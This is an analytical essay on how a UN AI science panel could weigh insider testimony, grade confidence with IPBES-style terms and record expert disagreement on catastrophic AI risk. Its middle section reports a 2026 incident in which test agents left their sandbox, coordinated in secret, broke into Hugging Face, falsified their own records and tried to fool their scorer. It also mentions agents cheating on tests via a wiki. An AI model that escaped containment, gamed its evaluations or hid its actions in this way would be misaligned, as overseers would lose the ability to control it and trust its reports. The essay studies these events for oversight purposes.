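Some company secrets deserve protection, because publishing the details of an attack would help other attackers. The rules the UK government published for the International AI Safety Report call for an open process, but make an exception for anything a government keeps confidential or classifies for security reasons. A panel can withhold such details and still state who examined them.

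The experience of people whom AI affects is the closer match to Indigenous knowledge. A speaker of a neglected language has a lifetime's experience of that language, even if the chatbot is new. The community may also have a claim to the recordings and stories that a developer wants for training. IPBES's rules on consent, credit and returning the results suit these people well, and a panel that spent all its effort on agreements with companies would be applying those rules to the wrong party.

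### Testimony about a catastrophe that hasn't happened

People can testify to steps that might lead to an AI catastrophe, though not to the catastrophe itself. Some arguments that humans will keep control depend on a company noticing a misbehaving system and stopping it. Employees may know whether the alarms work, how often managers override them and what happens to someone who proposes a delay.

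Staff may also be the only people outside management who know that something went wrong. According to the news site CTech, which cites Reuters, OpenAI officials knew for weeks that the company's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it to cheat on tests, but didn't disclose it. OpenAI said that the industry lacks clear standards for disclosing such events. Until those standards exist, a panel that won't listen to staff will miss some incidents.

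Users' experience can be relevant too. Suppose a model refuses to help with a biological weapon when asked in English but helps when asked in another language. A speaker of that language who discovers this has found a flaw in a safeguard against mass killing, even if the only harm so far in that language is petty fraud.

Most first-hand experience, however, concerns harms that already happen, such as fraud, discrimination and abusive images. Victims can describe these harms in detail but can say very little about whether people could stop a much more capable system. Insiders can't observe the future either. As governments were appointing the UN AI Panel, Euronews (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, a former safety researcher at Anthropic, had warned that "the world is in peril" from AI and other crises. Nobody can check that judgement as they could check a claim about a failed alarm. People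 who resign in alarm are also more likely to speak publicly than colleagues who stayed and have jobs to lose, so a panel can't treat either group as a fair sample.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the panel separates what a witness observed from what the same witness predicts. "We saw the alert and let the test run" is evidence about a safeguard, and it bears on catastrophic risk to the extent that the safeguard would matter in a catastrophe. "This will end in disaster" is an expert opinion. The panel should collect it by the same method as other experts' opinions, without giving it extra weight because the witness was an insider.

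### The Hugging Face incident in three accounts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their restricted test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each published a report on 26 August. The UN AI Panel followed with its first thematic brief on 21 September.

OpenAI could see the most, because it had the training records, the security alerts and the staff. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble to May, when agents began leaving messages for one another during training, some after receiving tasks they couldn't complete. A security alert on 27 June led staff to a similar message board in a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI took the compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later.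 The break-in happened between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't link the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July.

Much of OpenAI's account is embarrassing to the company, which makes it easier to believe. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed signals. Other parts of the account need outside support. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise at the time how significant the messages were. The staff on call in June could tell a panel what they passed on and whether they felt free to stop the test. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) complains that the company quotes almost none of the agents' reasoning and none of its employees' reasoning. Readers have to accept OpenAI's paraphrase of both.

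METR examined less of the company but much more of the agents' activity. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent six days at OpenAI instead of the two days originally planned. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack.

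The two reports differ on why the agents did it. According to OpenAI, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters for catastrophic risk because an agent that looks for ways around its overseer is more worrying than one that looks up the answers.

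METR is unusually open about the limits of its work. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. METR could not query the unreleased model behind most of the attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, though METR reports that nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the removals it marks. METR also edited the report's emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. It acknowledges that its wish not to deter other companies from using outside investigators affected some of its judgements, but it stands by its conclusions.

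The records were also too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that had played a small part in the attack. These agents made errors and often favoured the agents they were reviewing. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the attacking agents had falsified, though METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique. The general picture is probably sound because the messages, the transcripts and the agents' actions support one another, but the exact numbers deserve more caution.

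The UN AI Panel had no comparable access. Its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, interprets disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the brief uses "loss of control" to mean that people have no dependable way to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The preliminary report did not define the term. The brief also separates what happened from what might happen with more capable agents, and it doesn't estimate how likely or how near a severe loss of control is.

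The three documents aren't three independent confirmations, because METR's data came from OpenAI, OpenAI used METR's work in its own report, and the Panel relied on both. Hugging Face's records are the main separate source, and they allow at least one independent check. Hugging Face says it cut the agents off on 13 July, which matches what METR saw in the transcripts.

In the press release, Bengio says that three conditions that could lead to loss of control came together in this incident: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. This is a good use of a theoretical argument, because the evidence can show whether each condition was present. It can't show that the three are enough to cause a catastrophe, and people did stop these agents. The Panel reasonably replies that this doesn't guarantee people could stop more capable ones.

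*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the Panel misread the incident. The three writers question why the Panel chose this case, and see an ordinary failure of security and oversight that the brief has turned into a mystery about machines. OpenAI's own timeline partly supports this view, since people decided to let a test continue in June and to resume testing in July. The Panel does call neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson, but it considers it more serious that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, so the Panel's claim about training has to rest on OpenAI's disclosures and other research. The Panel could have added a sentence to make this clear.

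The incident is worth studying because it is unusually well documented, but that does not make it typical. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and that it wants developers to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst. A panel could say much more about patterns if it had such logs.

Tucker and his co-authors also object to treating an AI model's text as a record of its motives. The brief warns that words like "goal" and "try" are shorthand, but then describes agents that "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the group. The critics are right that nobody can tell from a transcript whether an agent was willing, but they go too far in dismissing the text as merely plausible output, because some agents wrote about falsifying their records and then did it. Such text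 can help to predict behaviour whether or not the agents have anything like a mind. A panel can report what the agents did (some ended their own runs in experiments that gave other agents information), quote the word they used for it ("sacrifice"), and label any claim about motive as an inference.

### An intake form for non-journal evidence

A panel could fill in a form like this before citing any source from outside the journals, and publish the form with its report. The example covers METR's investigation. The form has no field for a confidence term because the panel should grade a finding only after seeing all the evidence for it.

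| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the source? | An outside investigation by METR, with a researcher from Redwood Research, published on 26 August 2026 |
| What claim does the panel want to use? | About 1,200 agents communicated without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face |
| How do the investigators know? | They analysed messages and transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents, and checked samples by hand |
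| Who controlled access? | OpenAI, which supplied the data; the investigators could request more but could not search its systems themselves |
| What were the terms? | Seven agreed questions; OpenAI could remove non-public information; no fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Which other sources share its data? | OpenAI's technical report and the UN AI Panel's thematic brief |
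| What separate evidence supports it? | Hugging Face's date for cutting off the agents fits the transcripts; the panel still needs a separate check on the number of agents |
| Who may check the panel's wording? | METR, for accuracy; OpenAI, for factual errors, trade secrets and security risks only |
| What can't the panel use it for? | How often such incidents happen, how training caused this one, whether OpenAI managed it well, or how likely a catastrophe is |

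## Grading claims when evidence is thin

Once a panel has chosen its evidence, it has to tell readers how far they can rely on each finding. Two sentences in a summary can look equally solid even though a hundred field studies support one and a single preprint supports the other. IPBES therefore requires authors to attach fixed labels, called confidence terms, to the main findings in each chapter's executive summary and in the summary for policymakers.

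### The four-box model

IPBES adapted its labels for grading claims from a scheme that Moss and Schneider published in 2000, according to *IPBES four-box model*, a web page from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Authors place each finding on a grid, with the quantity and quality of the evidence on one axis and the level of agreement among studies and experts on the other. Each corner of the grid has a term, which IPBES defines in its guide for assessment authors.

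| Term | Evidence | Agreement | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well established | Robust | High | A comprehensive synthesis, or several independent studies, that agree | On farmland, wild bees become scarcer and less varied within a few hundred metres as one moves away from field margins and patches of natural habitat |
| Established but incomplete | Limited | High | General agreement, but few studies and no full synthesis, or studies that don't address the question precisely | Many wild bees and butterflies have declined in north-west Europe and North America |
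| Unresolved | Robust | Low | Several independent studies that reach different conclusions | How the harm that low doses of pesticide do to single insects affects whole colonies and populations |
| Inconclusive | Limited or none | Low | A suggestion or speculation with little or no evidence behind it | A new pesticide changes where bees choose to nest, though nobody has studied this in the field |

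The first three examples come from the pollination assessment, and the fourth is invented. The two findings about wild bees probably have different grades because one is much easier to study. Researchers can count bees at various distances from a hedge on almost any farm, but they can detect a decline over decades only where somebody kept good records at the start of that period.

Authors can mark an especially strong finding as "very well established" or "virtually certain". According to the guide, they should rarely need the second label, because they can usually state such a strong finding as fact.

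To choose a term, the authors look at the evidence and then judge agreement across the whole field, not just within their own team. IPBES warns that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. It suggests, as one remedy, that each author write down a grade before the discussion starts, so that the team can see who changed their mind and talk about why. This takes almost no effort, and a panel of 40 people with two famous co-chairs needs it at least as much as a chapter team does.

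### Following a finding back to its evidence

Readers can check a grade by tracing it back to the evidence. In the summary for policymakers, a number in curly brackets points to the matching statement in a chapter's executive summary. From there, readers can find the relevant section of the chapter and the research it cites. The section should contain a "traceable account" of the available evidence, how good and consistent it was, and how far experts agreed.

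Where confidence is low, the account should also explain why. IPBES distinguishes four causes. Authors may have used vague words that need defining. A system may be inherently unpredictable, like the weather or market prices, so research can improve estimates of the probabilities but never remove the uncertainty. The data or methods may be poor, which better studies could fix. Or people may view the same facts differently because they disagree about what matters. Organic farming, for example, looks less attractive to someone who cares more about wild land beyond the farm than about wildlife on it.

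An AI panel could use this part of the guide almost unchanged. A government told only that confidence in a claim about AI agents is low doesn't know whether to ask for a definition, fund experiments or make a value judgment itself.

### The likelihood scale

Confidence terms don't tell readers how probable an event is. IPBES has a separate scale for that.

| Likelihood term | Probability |
|---|---|
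| Virtually certain | More than 99% |
| Very likely | More than 90% |
| Likely | More than 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | Less than 33% |
| Very unlikely | Less than 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Less than 1% |

(In the guide's own diagram, the last three terms have a "more than" sign by mistake.)

The bands overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95 per cent is both likely and very likely. Authors start in the middle of the scale and move towards the ends only as far as the evidence allows. They may use the scale only for a well-defined outcome, and only when they can combine their own judgement with statistical analyses of observations, model results, or both. If they can estimate the probability more precisely, IPBES prefers that they give the range, such as 90–95 per cent. It forbids them to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't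 know, even if they would offer even odds when forced to bet.

"Virtually certain" appears on both scales, meaning very strong evidence with almost no disagreement on one and a probability above 99 per cent on the other. The guide tells authors not to read the first meaning as a probability, but a minister who sees the phrase in a summary cannot tell which scale it came from. An AI panel should use different terms for the two scales.

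Readers have trouble with such words even when a panel defines them. Budescu and colleagues tested the climate panel's very similar likelihood scale on members of the public in 24 countries, and reported in 2014 that people interpreted the terms as closer to 50 per cent than the panel had intended. People came nearer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared next to the words, so a panel should print both every time.

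Authors may also grade the same evidence differently. *Expertise for policy-relevant knowledge* (2023) examined the guide and online course that IPBES uses to train new authors, and identified grading confidence as one of the three main tasks they have to learn. IPBES gives its authors more formal instructions for such judgements than the climate panel does. This makes sense because its authors come from many disciplines and leave after one assessment, so without shared rules the quality of a report would depend on who wrote it. But the study covered only the training material, so it can't show whether two teams with the same evidence would choose the same term. A panel could find out by giving several teams the same studies and comparing their grades. The UN AI Panel already has seven working groups and could try this before its first full report.

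### Where the figure of 1 million species came from

The Global Assessment estimated in 2019 that around 1 million animal and plant species are threatened with extinction. The media reported the figure widely, though nobody had counted the species. Andy Purvis, a biodiversity researcher at the Natural History Museum in London, worked on the estimate and later published the four-step calculation behind it in *How did IPBES Estimate '1 Million Species At Risk of Extinction'*.

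1. *Estimate how many species exist.* Biologists have named about 1.7 million animals and plants, but many more remain undiscovered. The authors used a 2011 estimate of 8.1 million by Mora and colleagues. In well-studied groups, the numbers of orders, families, genera and species follow a regular pattern, and Mora and colleagues used that pattern to estimate how many species the poorly studied groups contain.
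2. *Separate the insects.* The authors put 5.5 million of the species down as insects, which left 2.6 million others.
3. *Estimate the threatened share of each.* The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) assesses species for its Red List. On average, about 25 per cent of species in the assessed groups are threatened. The sparse data for insects suggest 10 to 15 per cent, and the authors used 10.
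4. *Multiply and add.* Ten per cent of 5.5 million is 0.55 million, and 25 per cent of 2.6 million is 0.65 million. The sum is 1.2 million, which the authors rounded to 1 million because the inputs are so imprecise.

Purvis's explanations contain two small errors. He describes 5.5 million as three-quarters of the total, though it is 68 per cent, and one version gives 625,000 instead of 650,000. Neither error affects the rounded answer, but some of the assumptions do, and varying them shows which.

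| Change to the inputs | Threatened insects (millions) | Other threatened species (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.65 | 1.2 |
| 5% of insects are threatened | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.9 |
| 15% of insects are threatened | 0.83 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| Insects make up a full 75% of species | 0.61 | 0.51 | 1.1 |
| There are 5 million species in all | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.7 |
| There are 20 million species in all | 1.36 | 1.60 | 3.0 |

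Halving the share of threatened insects hardly changes the headline estimate of how many species are threatened. The total number of species has a much larger effect. Purvis writes that most of the careful recent estimates of that total fall between 5 and 20 million, and over that range the number of threatened species runs from 0.7 to 3 million if the proportions stay the same. IPBES deliberately chose a number towards the lower end.

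The summary for policymakers labels both the figure of 1 million threatened species and the 10 per cent estimate for insects "established but incomplete", and the 25 per cent average "well established". These grades are sensible, since a calculation can't be more certain than its weakest important input. But "established but incomplete" would also fit an estimate that could be wrong by only a tenth, so readers also needed a range, which "around 1 million" doesn't give.

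### The critics and the reply

In *A million threatened species?*, Purvis answered critics of the figure. Some had pointed out that the IUCN lists fewer than 28,000 threatened species. He replied that the IUCN had assessed only about 100,000 species and never offered its list as complete. Others suspected that the IUCN assesses the most endangered species first, which would make the estimate of 25 per cent too high. According to Purvis, it assesses either every species in a group or a representative sample. Patrick Moore, a consultant, objected to counting undescribed species. Purvis answered that these species tend to live in small areas, often where much of the habitat has already gone, so they are probably in more danger than the known ones.

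These are good answers, although Purvis was defending his own work and readers get the objections in his words. He also writes at some length about his critics' motives, which have no bearing on the arithmetic. His best support is a separate calculation in the same assessment, which used different data and a different method. It estimated that half a million land species no longer have enough habitat to survive in the long run unless people restore it. Lacking that habitat isn't quite the same as being threatened, but the two results are of similar size, and this kind of agreement deserves far more weight than agreement between people who used the same numbers.

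IPBES did worse on traceability. It released the summary before the chapters, so outsiders could not follow the reference to the calculation. Purvis first explained the calculation to the journalists and researchers who asked him, and wrote it up for everyone only after the figure had been in the news without it. An AI panel should publish the calculation behind any number likely to make headlines on the same day as the number.

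### How the UN AI Panel expresses confidence

The preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has neither confidence terms nor a likelihood scale. It lists subjects on which the Panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including AI's effects on jobs and its role in helping private groups make biological weapons. The list does not include loss of control. The Panel presents the list as examples, so the omission may mean nothing, but a reader could reasonably infer that the Panel can draw confident conclusions about loss of control. The report also gives numerical forecasts of AI's effect on productivity, which differ by an order of magnitude, but it discusses loss of control only in words.

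Without fixed terms for confidence, the wording varies in strength. At the July launch, Bengio said that science can't guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm, Xinhua reported. In a press release the same day, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that current safeguards "cannot keep pace" with AI's capabilities. The September press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, calls it an open question whether today's safeguards will work on agents that can understand them and plan around them, then states in the next sentence that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

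Saying that there are no guarantees is a much weaker claim than saying that a model is unravelling. Readers can't tell whether the Panel became more confident over the summer or someone just chose a stronger verb.

### Three AI claims, graded

The IPBES terms can be applied to AI, but the grade depends heavily on how the panel words the claim.

The claim that AI agents have broken their instructions in real systems is well established. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a clear case, and no human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The IPBES definition of "well established" calls for several independent studies, and the overlapping reports on this incident don't meet that standard. But one solid case is enough to show that something has happened, and OpenAI confirmed this one despite having strong reasons to deny it. The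 likelihood scale does not apply to events that have already happened.

The reason the agents broke into Hugging Face needs its own grade. Tucker and colleagues see poor corporate oversight, while the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes a sign of "goal misgeneralization", in which a system learns a goal in training that leads it astray in new situations. Both could be right, since poor oversight can let a badly trained agent act unchecked. But METR did not investigate the training, so any particular explanation is inconclusive for now. A panel that wrote "misaligned agents broke into Hugging Face (*well established*)" would be giving the explanation a grade that the evidence supports only for the break-in.

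The claim that present safeguards will fail for more capable systems could mean at least three things.

- *Nobody has shown that present safeguards will work on much more capable systems.* This is well established, because the systems don't exist and nobody has been able to run the test.
- *Some present safeguards become weaker as agents become more capable.* This is established but incomplete. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and the UN AI Panel finds that greater capability can help misaligned agents find loopholes and conceal what they do. But the evidence covers only some safeguards and only today's models.
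- *Present safeguards will fail.* This is inconclusive. It extrapolates from current systems to future ones, and much depends on which safeguard and which system the speaker has in mind.

A claim about AI safeguards would be easier to grade if the panel named the safeguard. A model that recognises a safety test can make the result worthless, but recognising tests doesn't help it reach a network it isn't connected to. IPBES also tells authors to grade a conditional finding separately from the finding it depends on. Here, one finding would be that future agents will recognise most safety tests, and the other would be that if they do, developers will miss dangerous behaviour. The second could be well established while the first remains uncertain.

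The last claim is that severe loss of control will occur by a given date. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, has considered losing control of AI the world's most pressing problem since 2016. It writes in *'Warning shots' for AI* that loss of control "could cause a global catastrophe within the next 1–10 years". Like Bengio's remark about guarantees, that sentence is consistent with almost any estimate of the risk, and ten years without a catastrophe would not prove it wrong.

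Replacing "could" with "will" and adding a date, such as the end of 2036, produces a claim people can eventually check. Its grade is "inconclusive". There are no past cases to analyse and no model tested against such cases, so a panel following the IPBES rules couldn't use the likelihood scale either. The UN AI Panel's September brief likewise gives no estimate. A panel could still collect experts' personal estimates if it presented them as opinions.

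The opposite claim, that no severe loss of control will occur by the end of 2036, is also inconclusive. Readers who find this odd are probably mistaking "inconclusive" for a probability.

### Where the model breaks down

A busy official who sees "inconclusive" beside a claim about disaster may well conclude that the experts looked into it and found little to worry about. For a panel on catastrophic risk, that is the most dangerous misreading of the term. IPBES's definitions don't help much. Its guide describes an inconclusive finding as based on "suggestion or speculation", which sounds like a dismissal, while its online glossary describes limited evidence and "major knowledge gaps". An AI panel should use the glossary's description. The UN AI Panel handles this well in its September press release, which states that the brief neither predicts severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty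 as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

The IPBES guide also advises authors to avoid the terms "unresolved" and "established but incomplete" where they can, by rewriting findings in terms of what is known. In a pollinator assessment, this makes the text clearer and usually does little harm. An AI panel that followed this advice would write mainly about things that have already happened, and its summary would gradually lose the risks its governments most need to hear about. Elsewhere, the guide tells authors not to leave out controversial events with severe consequences and very low probability just to reach consensus. For AI, the two pieces of advice conflict, and the panel should give priority to including these events.

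If two claims have equally thin evidence, IPBES labels the one that experts agree on "established but incomplete". Their agreement may be worth something, because experts know things that haven't reached the literature, but they may also agree because they all made the same assumption. Suppose ten teams estimated the number of threatened species, and all assumed there were 8.1 million species in total. Their estimates would agree closely, but they would all be wrong if the true total were 20 million.

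AI researchers may share many assumptions. Many forecasts are based on the assumption that future systems will learn in roughly the way current ones do, and both reassuring and alarming conclusions can depend on it. A panel could list the assumptions behind the experts' agreement in its traceable account and say whether anyone has tested them. It should also record whether the people who agree used separate data.

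The model does not account for severity. "An agent deleted a user's files" and "an agent shut down a hospital" would get the same term if the evidence were equally good. The figure of 1 million threatened species has a milder version of this flaw, because it combines the IUCN's vulnerable, endangered and critically endangered categories. Purvis explains that even vulnerable species have at least a 10 per cent chance of dying out within 100 years, while the danger for critically endangered ones is far greater.

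The likelihood scale is also too coarse at the bottom. It has one term for everything below 1 per cent, so an expert who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 200 and another who puts it at one in a million would both call it exceptionally unlikely. That is good enough for most questions about insects or forests, but much of the dispute about AI is over probabilities in that range. A panel could add terms for less than one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and so on, or use the numbers themselves.

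### Four separate entries

A panel could avoid most of these problems by reporting evidence, agreement, likelihood and severity separately for its most serious claims. The entries for the claims above might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Likelihood | Severity if true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents have broken instructions in real systems | Strong: company disclosures, an outside investigation and the victim's records | High on what happened, low on why | Has already happened | Limited in the July incident: intrusions into two companies' systems |
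| Some present safeguards become weaker as agents become more capable | Moderate: laboratory studies and some incidents, covering few safeguards | High within the UN AI Panel; the panel should also ask people outside it | No estimate; it depends on the safeguard | From minor to catastrophic, depending on what the safeguard protects |
| Present safeguards will fail for more capable systems | Thin: arguments and extrapolation from current models | The panel needs to ask | No estimate; nobody can yet run the test | From minor to catastrophic, as above |
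| Severe loss of control will occur by the end of 2036 | Thin: arguments and related incidents, but no past case | Low | No estimate from data or models; experts' opinions appear separately | Catastrophic |

An official reading the last row would see that the outcome is catastrophic, the evidence is thin and the experts disagree. The row gives no reason to think the event is improbable. When the panel has no likelihood to report, it should print "no estimate" and the reason, because readers will otherwise fill the blank space with their own guess.

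If the panel gives a likelihood, it should state the period that the likelihood covers. Suppose the chance of some disaster is 0.9 per cent a year and stays constant. The disaster is "exceptionally unlikely" in any single year. The chance that it happens at least once in ten years is 1 − 0.991¹⁰, or about 9 per cent, which is "very unlikely". Over fifty years the chance is about 36 per cent, which is "about as likely as not". Two people could quote different labels in good faith and believe they disagreed, even though both labels follow from the same annual risk.

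Separate entries take up more room than one italic phrase, and journalists will probably quote whichever entry makes the best story. Rating severity can also start the familiar argument over which harms matter most. The panel can limit that argument by describing each harm in plain terms, such as how many people it would affect and whether anyone could reverse it. The four IPBES terms would be enough for the great majority of findings, such as how many people use chatbots or how well AI translates Tigrinya.

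## Measuring and recording expert disagreement

A panel that lacks the data to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe can ask experts for their personal estimates, but these vary enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites two computer scientists at the extremes. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI (roughly, extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero.

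Most AI researchers fall between them. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high estimates. The organisers of the public event, at Harvard University, asked their audience an adapted version of the question, and the mean answer was 50.5 per cent. AI had advanced a good deal by then, but people who choose to attend such an event probably also worry about AI more than most.

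Asking AI models does little to help measure expert disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the 2023 question. Such models learn from human writing, so a panel shouldn't count them as 241 more experts.

### Two attempts to narrow the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether discussion can bring the two sides closer to agreement. Its tournament, held from June to October 2022, included 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurately predicting events up to about two years ahead. Participants made estimates, explained them and tried to persuade one another, and they could earn money for doing this well.

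*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives the Institute's main results. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 9 per cent. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, from any cause. For human extinction, the medians were 6 per cent for experts and 1 per cent for superforecasters. The groups differed most over AI. AI experts put the chance that it would cause extinction at 3 per cent, and superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent.

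Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since a wrong forecast for 2100 wouldn't embarrass them any time soon. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were about the long run. This pattern fits the explanation, but it would also fit a sincere belief that the danger comes late.

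The experts in the tournament weren't typical of their fields either. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and concern about such risks is common in that movement. Half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases too, so some of the disagreement about AI may be about how dangerous the world is in general.

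In 2023 the Institute ran a smaller "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, and published the results in 2024. Eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts read, wrote and talked over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

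Both groups could summarise their opponents' arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement. They also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change what one side believes. One of the best cruxes was whether METR would find before 2030 that AI systems could operate and survive on their own. The Institute expected the answer to remove only about 5 per cent of the disagreement.

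The two groups were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, such as a large fall in population or widespread misery. The sceptics' median estimate was then 30 per cent and the concerned group's was 40 per cent. A panel that asked only about extinction by 2100 would make these people look further apart than they are. The Institute had picked participants because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between the groups is weak evidence of how far apart two ordinary researchers would be.

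### How the forecasts have held up

By 2025 the Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across four AI measures, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

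Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both were too optimistic about climate technology, so the results don't establish that the experts are also right about catastrophe. The Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The typical forecaster also failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends. Thirty-eight questions, some about things like the price of hydrogen, are too few to rule out a modest link between skill and opinion on AI, but neither side can yet use its record to dismiss the other.

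Since 2025 the Institute has surveyed a standing group of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and superforecasters, alongside members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project. Because the Institute surveys the same people over time, it can tell whether a shift in the results comes from changed opinions or only from a change in who was surveyed.

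In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where electricity ranks at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Its paper *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who had answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose by 0.2 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best system would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success, but METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

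The next survey asked experts about catastrophe, defined as in the 2022 tournament, and gave them two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert forecasts.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
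|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two people could therefore differ fivefold about this century's risk only because they expect AI to develop at different speeds. This is useful to know because they will find out within a few years who was right about the speed. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. Another crux was whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a disaster killed a tenth of humanity, as some expected.

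Experts and superforecasters agreed far more about lesser harm. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. The public's median was 35 per cent. A panel could report a finding like this with little controversy among forecasters, and people will be able to check whether such an event happened.

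The survey closed on 10 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its numbers may already be out of date. The Institute followed it with *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers possible benefits such as longer lives. An AI panel that collects forecasts should also ask about benefits, or governments will see only part of what its experts expect.

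### Why experts disagree

Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning to find out why experts disagree. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought warnings of catastrophe were overstated and believed that people could always switch off a misbehaving system. The other saw future AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. Even so, 77 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

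Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the research on AI safety. About 63 per cent of respondents had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to want some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", which covers ways to supervise systems more capable than people, 15 per cent thought that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

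This is weak evidence that ignorance causes scepticism. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about it. Respondents who read a short passage about AI safety hardly changed their views. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration knew the arguments well and remained sceptical.

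The sample is also a problem because only about a tenth of those invited responded, and most of the few safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the study. At the time, 42 per cent of respondents thought that AI able to outdo the best human scientists was too far away to worry about. Fewer would probably say so after the last two years.

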